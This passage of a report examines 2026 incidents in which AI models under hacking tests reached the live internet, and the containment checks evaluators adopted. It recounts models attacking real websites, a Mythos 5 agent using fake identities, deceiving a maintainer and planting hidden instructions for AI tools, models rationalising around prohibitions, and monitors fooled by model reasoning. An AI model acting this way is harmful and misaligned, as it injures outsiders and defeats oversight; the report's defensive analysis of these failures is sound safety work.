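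Anthropic found further incidents in late September. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, report that an Anthropic model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. A State Department official said the department had processed none of the applications and nobody had hacked its systems. Police in Philadelphia also said they had received a false tip about a homicide from an Anthropic model.

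Curi and colleagues do not connect these incidents with Irregular. The incidents were not break-ins, and Anthropic may have considered them less severe than the four it had reported. But they affected outsiders, so the clean result of the larger scan does not prove that nothing else had happened.

### Representative Casar's questions about network logs

On 10 August Greg Casar, a Democratic US representative from Texas, and 21 colleagues wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In the letter, published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), they asked whether Anthropic had verified the integrity of its partner's environment and why Irregular had not detected the incidents. They also asked how Irregular logged and monitored the tests, and whether Anthropic had helped design or review those arrangements.

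Anthropic replied on 24 August. On 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and said Anthropic had not fully answered most of the questions or released the logs. He asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual activity before 23 July, including unexpected outgoing traffic. He also asked whether anyone had collected network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them.

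Casar described these as question 4 of the August letter, which he said Anthropic had not addressed. But question 4 was whether anyone had warned the company that it was at risk of such an incident. Question 6 was about logging and monitoring, but it did not mention outgoing traffic. Casar first asked the more precise question in September, so it is unfair to treat Anthropic's August reply as a refusal to answer it.

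If network logs existed, anyone searching them for public addresses could have found the open connection months earlier. Anthropic wrote in July that both companies could have reviewed "evaluation transcripts or network logs more thoroughly", which suggests that at least some logs existed. Anthropic did not say which company kept them or whose job it was to read them.

Casar asked Anthropic for a full response by 15 September, but it does not appear to have published one. Anthropic did answer another of his questions, whether the three July incidents were the only ones, by disclosing the fourth in its September assessment. Casar also wrote to OpenAI on 2 September and asked how often its models had gained unauthorised internet access during training or tests. In that letter, which is mainly about Hugging Face, he does not ask who checked Irregular's network (Casar, 2026).

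### Irregular's promised white paper

Irregular has promised a white paper on how to run hacking tests safely, including standards for internet access. OpenAI said on 4 August that it looked forward to taking part. The Record pointed out that Irregular gave no publication date. The paper does not appear to have been published.

Irregular says that it has fixed the problems, expanded its manual review of what models do and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It has published few details that outsiders could check. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," a critic named Woodward told The Record, pointing to the lack of dates, named people responsible for the repairs and criteria for judging them. Irregular could answer much of that criticism by publishing the results of a connectivity test on each type of machine, with the date and the name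 of whoever ran it, without revealing anything about its tests of AI models.

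## Anthropic's required checks before a cyber evaluation

On 31 August 2026 Anthropic admitted that its hacking tests had relied largely on one defence, the configuration of the test environment. When that configuration was wrong, as it was at Irregular, little else kept the model from reaching real companies. Anthropic said it had also needed explicit limits in the prompt, a process for checking that sandboxes were isolated, and monitoring that allowed intervention during a run. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to have all of these in place, and says it follows the same practices.

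Anthropic was already working to improve its security while some of the incidents were happening. In early April it began a company-wide security effort that took priority over other work, and it temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and used its own models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes. "What this work missed was evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all," the company wrote. Anthropic therefore already had two of the methods that would have helped most, but had not made sure that anyone used them on the network where Irregular ran Anthropic's models. It monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally had software review a sample of transcripts afterwards.

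### No internet by default, and proof of it

Hacking tests now run by default with no outside connection except the one to the model. The settings file gives Anthropic and Irregular a written record of the intended network setup, but it doesn't prove that the network is isolated. Anthropic had already believed that Irregular's environments were offline, so the default would have changed little without the accompanying requirement to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

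Verification can show that the network behaves as intended only from the places where someone tests it. Anthropic's September assessment shows how much the choice of place matters. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the model's own container had direct internet access. Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found during the exercise. The research model got online through its targets, which were connected to the internet, and the early version of Opus 4.6 found the same route. Trying to open a website from the model's starting machine would have revealed the fault in the first case but probably not in the other three.

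The checker therefore has to try every machine the model might control by the end of the exercise, with every credential it might have collected by then. Whoever wrote the scenario knows which machines and credentials these are, so the evaluator is better placed than the developer to run this check. A useful record lists each attempted connection with its date, machine, credentials and result, because a form marked "isolation verified" could have looked the same in all four cases.

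It is also unclear how often partners must do this. "Before every evaluation" could mean once before a set of thousands of runs, so a partner could follow the wording and still miss an open path in a later version of the test.

### Having the model attack the sandbox

Anthropic's next practice is sandbox red-teaming, which begins with the model examining the configuration. This step takes few resources and needs no network traffic. The model might find, for example, that a target machine has a connection that the starting machine lacks. It can find mistakes only in the files it receives, so the evaluator should keep a list of those files with the findings.

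The supervised escape attempt comes next, ideally inside a second sandbox, but the second sandbox can hide a gap in the first. Suppose the inner sandbox has an accidental internet connection, which the outer one blocks. The model tries to get online, fails, and reports that it could not escape. The evaluator then removes the outer sandbox for the real test, and the connection works. To detect such a connection beforehand, the evaluator can record traffic at the outer boundary, because anything that arrives there has already left the inner sandbox. Keeping the outer sandbox for the real test would be even better.

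An hour of trying to escape is also too short a test for runs that last a day or more. Anthropic says partners should "ideally" test at length before they begin, because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs. Partners with 48 to 72 hours for the whole job will be tempted to treat the longer testing as optional.

The transcript of the attempt is worth keeping because it shows how hard the model tried. A failed escape shows little about the sandbox if the model barely tried, and some models try much more than others. In one set of simulations, Anthropic gave models coding tasks that they could complete only by crossing a sandbox boundary. Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 never did. Nobody had told these models to escape, so they might behave differently under a direct instruction.

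### Confirming that the task can be solved

Anthropic also asks partners to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle. This affects containment as well as fair scoring, because a model given an impossible task or an offline target often tries other ways to finish.

The best numbers come from OpenAI's ExploitGym tests, whose creators had said that some of the tasks might be impossible. The 198 tasks (of 898) that no model had ever solved made up 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board. Relative to their numbers, the unsolved tasks came up there

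(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as often as the solved ones.

The difference is very large, but it doesn't show that impossibility was the cause. Some of the 198 tasks may be solvable but too hard for current models. Agents also tend to spend longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that the longer a model could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the message board. A solvability check removes only the impossible tasks. An evaluator could remove all 198, but the test would then be worse at measuring a stronger model that might solve some of them.

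Inspect Cyber, AISI's software for hacking tests, includes a way to do the check. According to its manual, *Configuration Validation*, the evaluator writes a script that carries out a known solution, runs it in the test environment without a model, and scores the result as usual. Any score below perfect suggests a mistake in the setup. In one example from the manual, a change to Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, made many tasks impossible. Developers who ran their solutions automatically after each software change would have noticed early enough to fix it. The manual also advises against scripts that rely on inside knowledge, such as a password, because they don't show that a model could find that information itself.

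The saved scores are good evidence that the tasks worked when the script ran, but a task can break later. The research model's target shut down partway through the run because someone had set it to operate for only 24 hours. The early version of Opus 4.6 disabled its target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The model identified that the task had become impossible and tried to abort, but a misconfiguration in Anthropic's testing software kept the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times. A solution script would probably have succeeded at the start of both runs.

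Evaluators should therefore monitor the target during long runs and test the command that lets the model give up. Anthropic has some evidence that such a command helps. It replayed the research model's run with added instructions that allowed the model to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When the replay started from the model's discovery that the target was down, the model gave up within four turns every time. When the replay started while the model was debating whether the internet was real, the model gave up within ten turns in 40% of cases. The practices that Anthropic published in August don't include a working way to stop, although one would be easy to add.

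### Telling the model what it may touch

Anthropic now wants every prompt to state which targets, actions and parts of the network are in scope. None of the prompts in the four incidents did this. It also wants partners to phrase the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access".

The claim is risky because its writer may be wrong about the network, as Anthropic was in Irregular's tests, and the model may then mistake real websites for part of the simulation. The instruction gives the model a reason not to use the connection even if it is open by mistake, and the model can recognize being online as a sign that something has gone wrong.

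This reasoning is persuasive, but Anthropic does not report a direct comparison of the two sentences. It did test something similar by replaying the Mythos 5 run from points near the harmful actions with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model had read, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays. When one turn followed the reminder, it stopped in 55%, and when three turns did, it stopped in 40%. Without a reminder, it never stopped.

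Judging by those figures, a limit stated once at the top of a prompt may have little influence after hundreds of actions. But Mythos 5 was already well into its attack in these replays, and a limit stated at the outset might have prevented the attack. Partners could repeat the scope throughout the run.

OpenAI got more encouraging results in preliminary experiments with ExploitGym. Models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the instructions and surrounding software from its products. Those instructions encourage models to stay within bounds, but because OpenAI changed the software at the same time, it is hard to know how much the wording contributed.

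A model can also be told the scope and still act outside it. Anthropic built simulated capture-the-flag tests whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than in an ordinary test. In other simulations, models reasoned that explicit prohibitions didn't apply, for instance by deciding that publishing a package to a registry wasn't an attack on it. The saved prompt is useful after an incident because it shows what the evaluator told the model, but it doesn't contain the model.

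### Monitoring the run

The remaining practice is live monitoring of the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. The monitor has to be given the scope of the exercise, and if the model goes outside it, the monitor should alert a person and end the run. This gives the evaluator a chance to catch mistakes missed before the run. Monitoring also leaves a log of alerts, which can show whether the monitor was working.

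Anthropic uses a stronger safeguard in its own tests than it requires of partners. Its classifier blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect, then ends the task and alerts a person. Partners need only end the run once the model has violated the scope, and by then the first forbidden action may be complete. This matters little if the action was a scan of an outside address, but a model can publish a malicious package in one action, and the package stays online after the run ends.

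The filters on released models can't do this job. When Anthropic ran them on the transcripts of its first three incidents, they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), probably because the instructions described an attack, so they would stop a legitimate hacking test just as quickly.

Anthropic says its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour from the incidents. It designed them after the incidents, so this is weaker evidence that they would catch new kinds of failure. Its results with another monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, show partners the risk of letting a monitor read the model's reasoning. That monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and gave it only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged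 about 50%. A network alert for public addresses doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't depend on what the model writes.

### A target that shares its name with a real website

The Opus 4.7 incident is a good case for testing the whole list. Irregular's fictional company had nearly the same name as a real one with a live website. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without finding the flag. It then looked for anything else belonging to the company, found the real website and attacked it.

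| Practice | Effect in this case | Would it have stopped the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| No internet by default | None on its own, since Anthropic already thought the network was closed | Only with correct settings |
| Verified configuration | An attempted connection from the model's container would have succeeded and exposed the mistake | Yes, once someone closed the path |
| Examination and escape attempt | The model would probably have found the connection | Probably |
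| Solvability check | It might have revealed the difficulty that the model had in reaching its target | Not reliably |
| Explicit scope | It would have excluded the real website, if the evaluator listed addresses | Probably |
| Live monitoring | A network rule would have flagged the first contact with the website | Yes, if the run ended quickly enough |

The scope has to identify machines by address because a prompt that authorised attacks on the company by name could seem to cover a real business with the same name. Opus 4.7 identified the website as real but treated it as an authorised target because the name matched and it could reach the site from the exercise.

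Anthropic's replays support this explanation. In unaltered replays from the point where the model discovered the website, it acted against the site about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record for a business several years old lowered the rate only to 67%. A banner saying access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was reading pages or data. An explicit note from the operator that access was prohibited reduced it to zero.

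A monitor would have had a short time to act. A bulk download of users' email addresses began about 25 actions after the website was discovered, and a user account was deleted about 70 actions after that. A person reviewing a sample of transcripts the following week would have been too late to stop either.

Anthropic's practices do not include checking invented names. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model could use the package name because nobody had registered it, so a search for existing uses would have found no problem. If the network might be open, the evaluator has to register package names as well as domains.

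### Anthropic's own sandboxes and training environments

Anthropic used automated monitors to search transcripts from its recent internal tests of unreleased models, including tests unrelated to hacking. In tests run inside the company's sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. The company was still working on the misconfigurations at the end of August.

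This is reassuring about harm to outsiders, but less so about the checks. If models were using configuration mistakes in Anthropic's own sandboxes, the weakness wasn't limited to its partners. Anthropic doesn't say how many mistakes it found or how serious they were. The reassuring result applies only to tests inside its sandbox tooling. In August, the company was still building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. It has since moved its high-risk hacking sandboxes to stronger isolation and is having unreleased models try to break them.

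In the spring, Anthropic had carried out a more thorough review of the environments in which models practise tasks during training. By then, it was producing these environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month, rebuilt the underlying software and asked their owners to test and repair them. It flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems including broken tasks, misconfigurations and ways for a model to earn rewards by cheating. Every repaired environment needed a new certification before returning to training.

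The review mainly assessed task quality, so the 10% does not measure how common open internet connections were. But training on bad tasks can make models harder to contain. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, then put it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face breach. The model attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models did, according to Anthropic's September assessment.

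Anthropic also found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. It is tightening the rules for dismissing warnings. A partner that certifies its own sandbox could make the same mistake, and a deadline could give it another reason to decide that a warning is harmless.

### Who checks the partners?

In August Anthropic said it had "asked" its partners to commit to the practices. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that the company would require this commitment. In September Anthropic described the practices as requirements for partners running unreleased models without hacking safeguards. It has not said what evidence a partner must submit, who reads it, or what happens to a partner that skips a step.

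Anthropic is well placed to enforce the rules because every run needs access to its model. It could withhold that access until the partner had sent the connection log, the solution scores and the results of the escape attempt. Without a requirement like this, Anthropic has only the partner's promise that the environment is isolated. SC Media's commentary points out that such a promise can't replace evidence that will still be useful if the promise proves false.

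The commentary recommends keeping a dated record of every run that lists the version of the test environment, the network policy actually in force, the targets and the state of the model's safeguards. It also recommends that contracts require evaluators to notify a customer of a serious defect in any environment used in the customer's tests, even if someone else's test revealed it. Such a requirement would have been useful in July, when Anthropic discovered a problem at Irregular that also affected OpenAI.

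NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report from October, says that six METR employees have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. METR might therefore be able to find out whether Anthropic collects evidence from its partners. The reported access is to Anthropic's systems, so METR would still need a partner's cooperation to test that partner's network.

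In August, Anthropic promised to refine the practices with its partners and extend them beyond evaluations. It was also preparing companion practices for organisations with access to Mythos 5, which also use the model without hacking safeguards. Anthropic appears to have published neither a revised list nor the companion practices, although the September experiments gave it good reasons to require repeated scope reminders and a working way for the model to stop.

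## The UK AI Security Institute and tests that need internet access

AISI deliberately gave models internet access in its July 2026 hacking test, so a check of the network settings beforehand would have shown them set as intended. Some of the models then used the connection against real people. Anthropic's default of no internet access would have prevented this, but AISI wanted to measure what a model could do with the resources of a human attacker. Its staff had to judge whether the test needed a live connection and what a model might do with one, which they could not learn from a connectivity check.

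### The test of July 2026

AISI tests models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where a model works through many steps to reach a protected piece of data. In July, it ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new range with an existing one. Virtual machines separated the models from the institute's other systems. AISI had switched off the developers' hacking filters.

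Between 25 and 28 July, models took 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8%. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) cautions that 17 against 2 is "a count, not a rate", but AISI published the number of runs for both models, so a rough rate can be calculated.

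| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The difference is large, but AISI has not established that it tested the two models under matching conditions. The runs also influenced one another. One Mythos 5 agent publicly posted its account details for other agents on the same task, and later agents used them. The 8% figure is therefore a poor basis for predicting the results of another batch of runs.

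In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It had searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and found a repository whose name matched a keyword from the range's theme, and a developer whose email domain matched an entry in the test environment's network records. The agent wrongly concluded that compromising the software would give it control of a machine inside the range. A coincidence of names had also led models to a real company in Irregular's test. Looking up invented company names would not catch every such coincidence, because an evaluator can hardly check every word that a model might search for.

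The agent created false identities, pressed the project's maintainer to accept the code and left hidden instructions for AI coding tools. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, recognised the code as malicious and warned the maintainer. The agent denied this and used a second account to vouch for the first. Demir doubted his conclusion until he ran the code in his own sandbox. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, though it admits that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

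AISI had provided the internet connection so that agents could download tools. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and agents in four Mythos 5 runs also used outside services to make attack tools in the test environment reachable from the internet, which AISI had not planned for.

### What AISI had reviewed before granting access

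AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable with earlier generations of models, but says it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Its public summary of the incident does not describe a separate review of the connection for this test.

The agents received no instruction against misusing the connection or deceiving people. AISI says it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions. The institute already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations, so the loosest limits applied to the tests in which models had their filters off and were supposed to attack things. AISI chose these limits because it wanted realistic tests, but this meant relying on the models' own restraint in the tests where it had the most reason not to.

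AISI's list of publications shows that the institute had examined other parts of its containment that year. In March it released SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tests for whether an agent can break out of a container. In early July it described using advanced models to search its research platform for configuration mistakes. These projects could reveal escapes and open paths, but neither would have flagged a connection that AISI had approved.

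A more useful warning came on 21 July, four days before the first out-of-scope actions, when AISI reported finding cheating in all its hacking evaluations. A model that takes forbidden shortcuts inside a test might also take them outside it, so the result was a good reason to reconsider internet access before starting another test.

The team also missed a mistake in the prompt, which in several runs led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the intended scope. The solution scripts that AISI recommends for its Inspect Cyber software might not have caught this, because a script can solve the range without using the prompt. Someone would have had to compare the exact prompt with the intended solution. Correcting the prompt would probably have helped, but some agents behaved the same way even with correct instructions.

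### How AISI found the actions

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network, which hides where traffic comes from. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines.

AISI responded quickly, but the alert came late, since the out-of-scope actions had begun on 25 July. Detection also depended partly on luck. The agent had turned to the anonymity network to get round restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosts the open-source project. If GitHub had let the agent sign up easily, AISI might have noticed later, because traffic to GitHub would have looked normal in a test where agents could download tools. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation while it ran.

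AISI then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert analysis, and began searching older tests for similar behaviour. It had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts by the time iTnews reported on the incident. It also said it planned to work with METR on an independent review.

### The changes announced on 1 October

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the incident and promised to make three changes before resuming them. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026), AISI announced that it had made the changes and completed a first phase of security work, and that it could resume most of its evaluations that week. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity authority, supported the work.

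In August, AISI said that staff would have to justify internet access for each test instead of receiving it by default, and that it would build detailed network controls into its ranges. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* later reported that AISI had decided to run future evaluations without internet access. Both accounts can be true if tests are offline by default and AISI allows limited exceptions.

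The institute also introduced real-time monitoring, which it had said could flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run. This could have made a large difference in July, because even a monitor that blocked only the most obvious deception would have had 34 hours to detect it.

AISI's remaining commitment was to redesign the tests and their environments. Designers should now assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, and limit in advance what it could do if it does. AISI also planned extra checks that each task is correctly described and can be solved in the intended way, which would address the mistake in the July prompts.

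Experiments published on 23 October support AISI's decision to put more weight on network limits. The institute gave Mythos 5 a summary of the model's actions so far, edited to describe the target as a real person unconnected with the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), the model attacked just as often. In some cases it agreed that an attack would be harmful and then went ahead.

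*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic ran separate replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. A better-behaved model would therefore have reduced the risk considerably. But evaluators test a new model partly to find out how it behaves, so they can't choose the network settings on the assumption that it will behave well.

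### What remains unfinished

AISI could resume "most" of its evaluation activity on 1 October, so some tests were still on hold. It described the completed changes as one phase of continuing work. On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He described work on risks and safeguards in general, so his remarks don't show that hacking tests with internet access had restarted.

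Outside confirmation is also incomplete. AISI's list of publications up to 26 October includes its own follow-up to the incident but no review by METR. If a review covered the new environment, reviewers could test whether the network controls and monitoring work, as well as explain what went wrong in July.

The institute wants lessons like these to become common practice. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes working with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards. The institute is not seeking to impose requirements, so another evaluator can still run a hacking test with open internet access and no live monitor.

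### Do hacking tests need the live internet?

Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical in tests. Real attackers rely on the internet, so a model tested without it may fail at an attack that it could carry out after release. The developer might then release the model with too few safeguards. Irregular accepts that a connection may let models exceed the boundaries of the test, but considers the loss of realism a serious problem too.

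This argument is reasonable for some tests, but people making it need to specify what the model would use the internet for, because testers can often replace a particular use with something safer.

| Use of the internet | Possible substitute | What the substitute may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading tools | Packages loaded before the test | Tools that nobody expected the model to need |
| Reading about software or a target | Saved copies of web pages | Recent pages and anything outside the copy |
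| Running servers outside the victim's network | A second simulated network | Checks and limits at real hosting companies |
| Deceiving people | Simulated people, or volunteers who have agreed to take part | Reactions of people who don't expect a test |

AISI said it made the connection in July mainly for the first reason, so preloaded packages might have met much of the need. Irregular's general argument is also weaker when applied to its own tests. The company said the internet access in its faulty tests was unintentional, so it had designed one of its most sophisticated evaluations to work without internet access.

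Saved web pages also have to contain what the task requires. In September, OpenAI's agent began looking for a way to get online after its searches of an offline copy failed.

A tester can limit internet access to a short list of sites, reached through a monitored gateway. Three US agencies recommended this on 16 October in voluntary practices for AI training and testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They also advise operators to attack their own controls before relying on them and, after an incident, to confirm that monitors, site lists and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents.

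A list of permitted sites would not have been enough at AISI if it had included GitHub, which is an obvious site to permit when models need to download software. The gateway would also have had to stop agents from creating accounts, posting comments or submitting code. Read-only access would have prevented the attempt to get malicious code accepted through GitHub. It is less realistic than an open connection, but it removes the agents' ability to act against outsiders. Tests that measure that ability need a simulation.

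### What AISI measured in simulation

On 28 September AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Such attacks compromise software that the victim uses, as the Mythos 5 agent tried to do in July. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports that a pre-release version of Astra without its hacking filters carried out these attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

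AISI could therefore study the most alarming behaviour from July without giving a model access to a real maintainer. It could also let an attack finish, whereas an evaluator working on the live internet has to stop the agent as early as possible and so learns less about whether the attack would have succeeded.

Simulated runs can also be repeated more safely than live ones. Mythos 5 acted out of scope in 9 of its 43 live runs. Even if those runs had been independent, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would be about 11% to 35%. The same rate over 1,000 simulated runs would narrow the interval to about 18% to 23%. Collecting 1,000 live runs would be irresponsible, because the model would attack third parties in about a fifth of them.

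However, the result depends heavily on the scenario. The two models ranked in the opposite order in OpenAI's own simulation, where GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked the infrastructure around a hacking test and Astra never did. The simulations involved different targets and may have used different versions of Astra, so the results don't contradict each other, but neither is a general measure of how well a model stays within its task.

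### What a simulation may miss

A model that recognises a simulation may behave differently from one that thinks its actions are real. In April, AISI described placing an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. AISI warned that an agent with this kind of awareness may no longer act as it would in ordinary use.

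A simulated test could be wrong in either direction, because a model might behave better if it suspects that someone is watching, or worse if it believes nobody can get hurt. Simulated people are a particular weakness of such tests. Demir hesitated when two accounts argued with him, but a scripted maintainer would hesitate only if the designer had planned for it.

An agent with a live connection may still doubt that it is acting in the real world. According to iTnews, the Mythos 5 agent considered whether its surroundings were real and leaned towards thinking that GitHub was. It still appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. AISI accepted the danger of a live test but still can't be certain how far the agent believed that its actions were real.

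Live access is easiest to justify when a test depends on something nobody can simulate well, such as the current state of a large public service. Even then, a team could run a simulation first and go online only if a specific question remained. If the model attacks simulated outsiders in a quarter of runs, the team already has a good reason not to connect it.

### AISI's sandboxing tools and the choices they leave to users

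AISI's decisions about isolation matter beyond its own tests because other organisations use its software. It released its sandboxing toolkit in August 2025, and has helped the US government's CAISI, METR and Apollo Research, another AI evaluator, adopt it. The toolkit adds three kinds of sandbox to Inspect:

- Docker Compose runs one or more containers and is the easiest way to start.
- Kubernetes manages larger groups of containers, and starts or stops them as demand changes.
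- Proxmox runs virtual machines, which give stronger isolation for high-risk tests.

These options mainly concern host isolation, and the user sets tool and network limits separately. A team could choose Proxmox and still connect the virtual machine to the open internet, much as AISI did with its own virtual machines in July.

AISI built the toolkit partly because existing sandboxes were too restrictive. Some could run code safely but did not let an agent use the internet or a file system. The toolkit's flexibility makes it useful for many kinds of tests, but users can't assume from its name that a particular sandbox is isolated.

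An accompanying protocol helps users match the isolation to the risk. AISI expects the senior person responsible for an evaluation and its technical lead to choose the level of isolation case by case. When AISI released the toolkit, it was mainly concerned that agents might accidentally damage infrastructure, and it was also preparing for models that deliberately attack their sandboxes. A team that considered only those dangers could choose strong host isolation and give too little attention to strangers on the internet.

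### Who configured the Kimi K3 test?

The day after AISI disclosed its incident, the US security company Frontier Security announced that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, had reached the internet during a hacking test. The test environment used AISI's Inspect framework. According to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), Kimi K3 downloaded the test's answers from GitHub and read the solution. Forkast reports that the model did not try to attack any outside system.

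Accounts of the cause differ. RANE's *china moonshot ai escapes sandbox during testing* (2026) attributes it to a network misconfiguration in AISI's sandbox software. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, places the test in the UK. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* cites Frontier Security's narrower explanation that the fault was in the network settings of an environment built with Inspect.

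The last account fits best with how the software works. Users configure Inspect themselves, so Frontier Security was most likely responsible for the settings, though this is inferred from its role in running the test. AISI and CAISI had assessed Kimi K3 together in a separate evaluation in July, and confusion between the two evaluations might explain why the OECD entry mentions the UK.

AISI could still share some responsibility if its software made the mistake easy. Inspect's manual warns that a custom configuration can restore internet access by accident. If that happened here, Frontier Security missed the warning and Inspect lacked a check that would have stopped the run. Trying to open GitHub from inside the sandbox would have revealed the connection, whether or not a custom configuration was the cause.

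The model used an open path without having to break anything, though several headlines called this an escape. Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, said the company had "found a leak in the sandbox". He took the model's use of it as a sign of weaker internal restraint. The incident is only weak evidence that Kimi K3 is worse than its competitors, because AISI had found cheating in all its own hacking evaluations two weeks earlier.

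Kimi K3 is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download and test it without involving Moonshot. Moonshot therefore cannot withhold access until an evaluator has verified the sandbox.

The case also weakens the argument that internet access makes a test more realistic. If the answers are online, a connected model can score well without solving anything, and the evaluator learns little about its hacking ability. Read-only access would have blocked the code submission at AISI, but it would not have helped here because Kimi K3 only needed to read the answers. Frontier Security would have had to block the pages with the answers or disconnect the sandbox from the internet.

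## What outside investigators and security researchers say about the checks

Outside investigators have examined how the models behaved in 2026 more closely than the checks that should have kept them contained. METR and Redwood Research have reviewed what happened at OpenAI, and METR has an agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents. Most other critics had to rely on what the companies disclosed. Their best-known proposal, made in an open letter of October 2026, is that developers disconnect models with hacking skills from the internet by default. That would have prevented most of the year's incidents if someone had also confirmed that the models were disconnected. Other writers have proposed ways to record or grade such checks.

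### What METR and Redwood examined at OpenAI

The outside review of the Hugging Face breach by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Studying these can help explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but it is less useful for judging OpenAI's checks. The review covers 26 June to 13 July, so it starts a month after an OpenAI team first saw models on the internet and ends a week before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. That period includes the 7 July restart, but records of what agents wrote can't show who approved it or what that person knew.

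The evidence about agent behaviour is unusually good because two organisations held separate records of the breach. SC Media reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions. Its commentary also says the independent review showed how much investigators can reconstruct from detailed traces. Outsiders have no similar evidence for checking OpenAI's statement that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox beforehand.

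METR and Redwood's pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems is more relevant to infrastructure, but the reviewers had not verified OpenAI's repairs. Systems need to be tested again after repairs, as OpenAI learned in July when agents got through its rebuilt package server within about a day.

In *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*, MacKenzie describes a letter from a coalition of AI policy and safety leaders asking the government to open an independent investigation with the support of outside auditors. METR and Redwood depended on OpenAI's cooperation, but a government investigator with legal powers could demand internal messages and question the staff who let the June run continue. That would make it easier to find out why the checks failed.

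### METR's agreement with Anthropic

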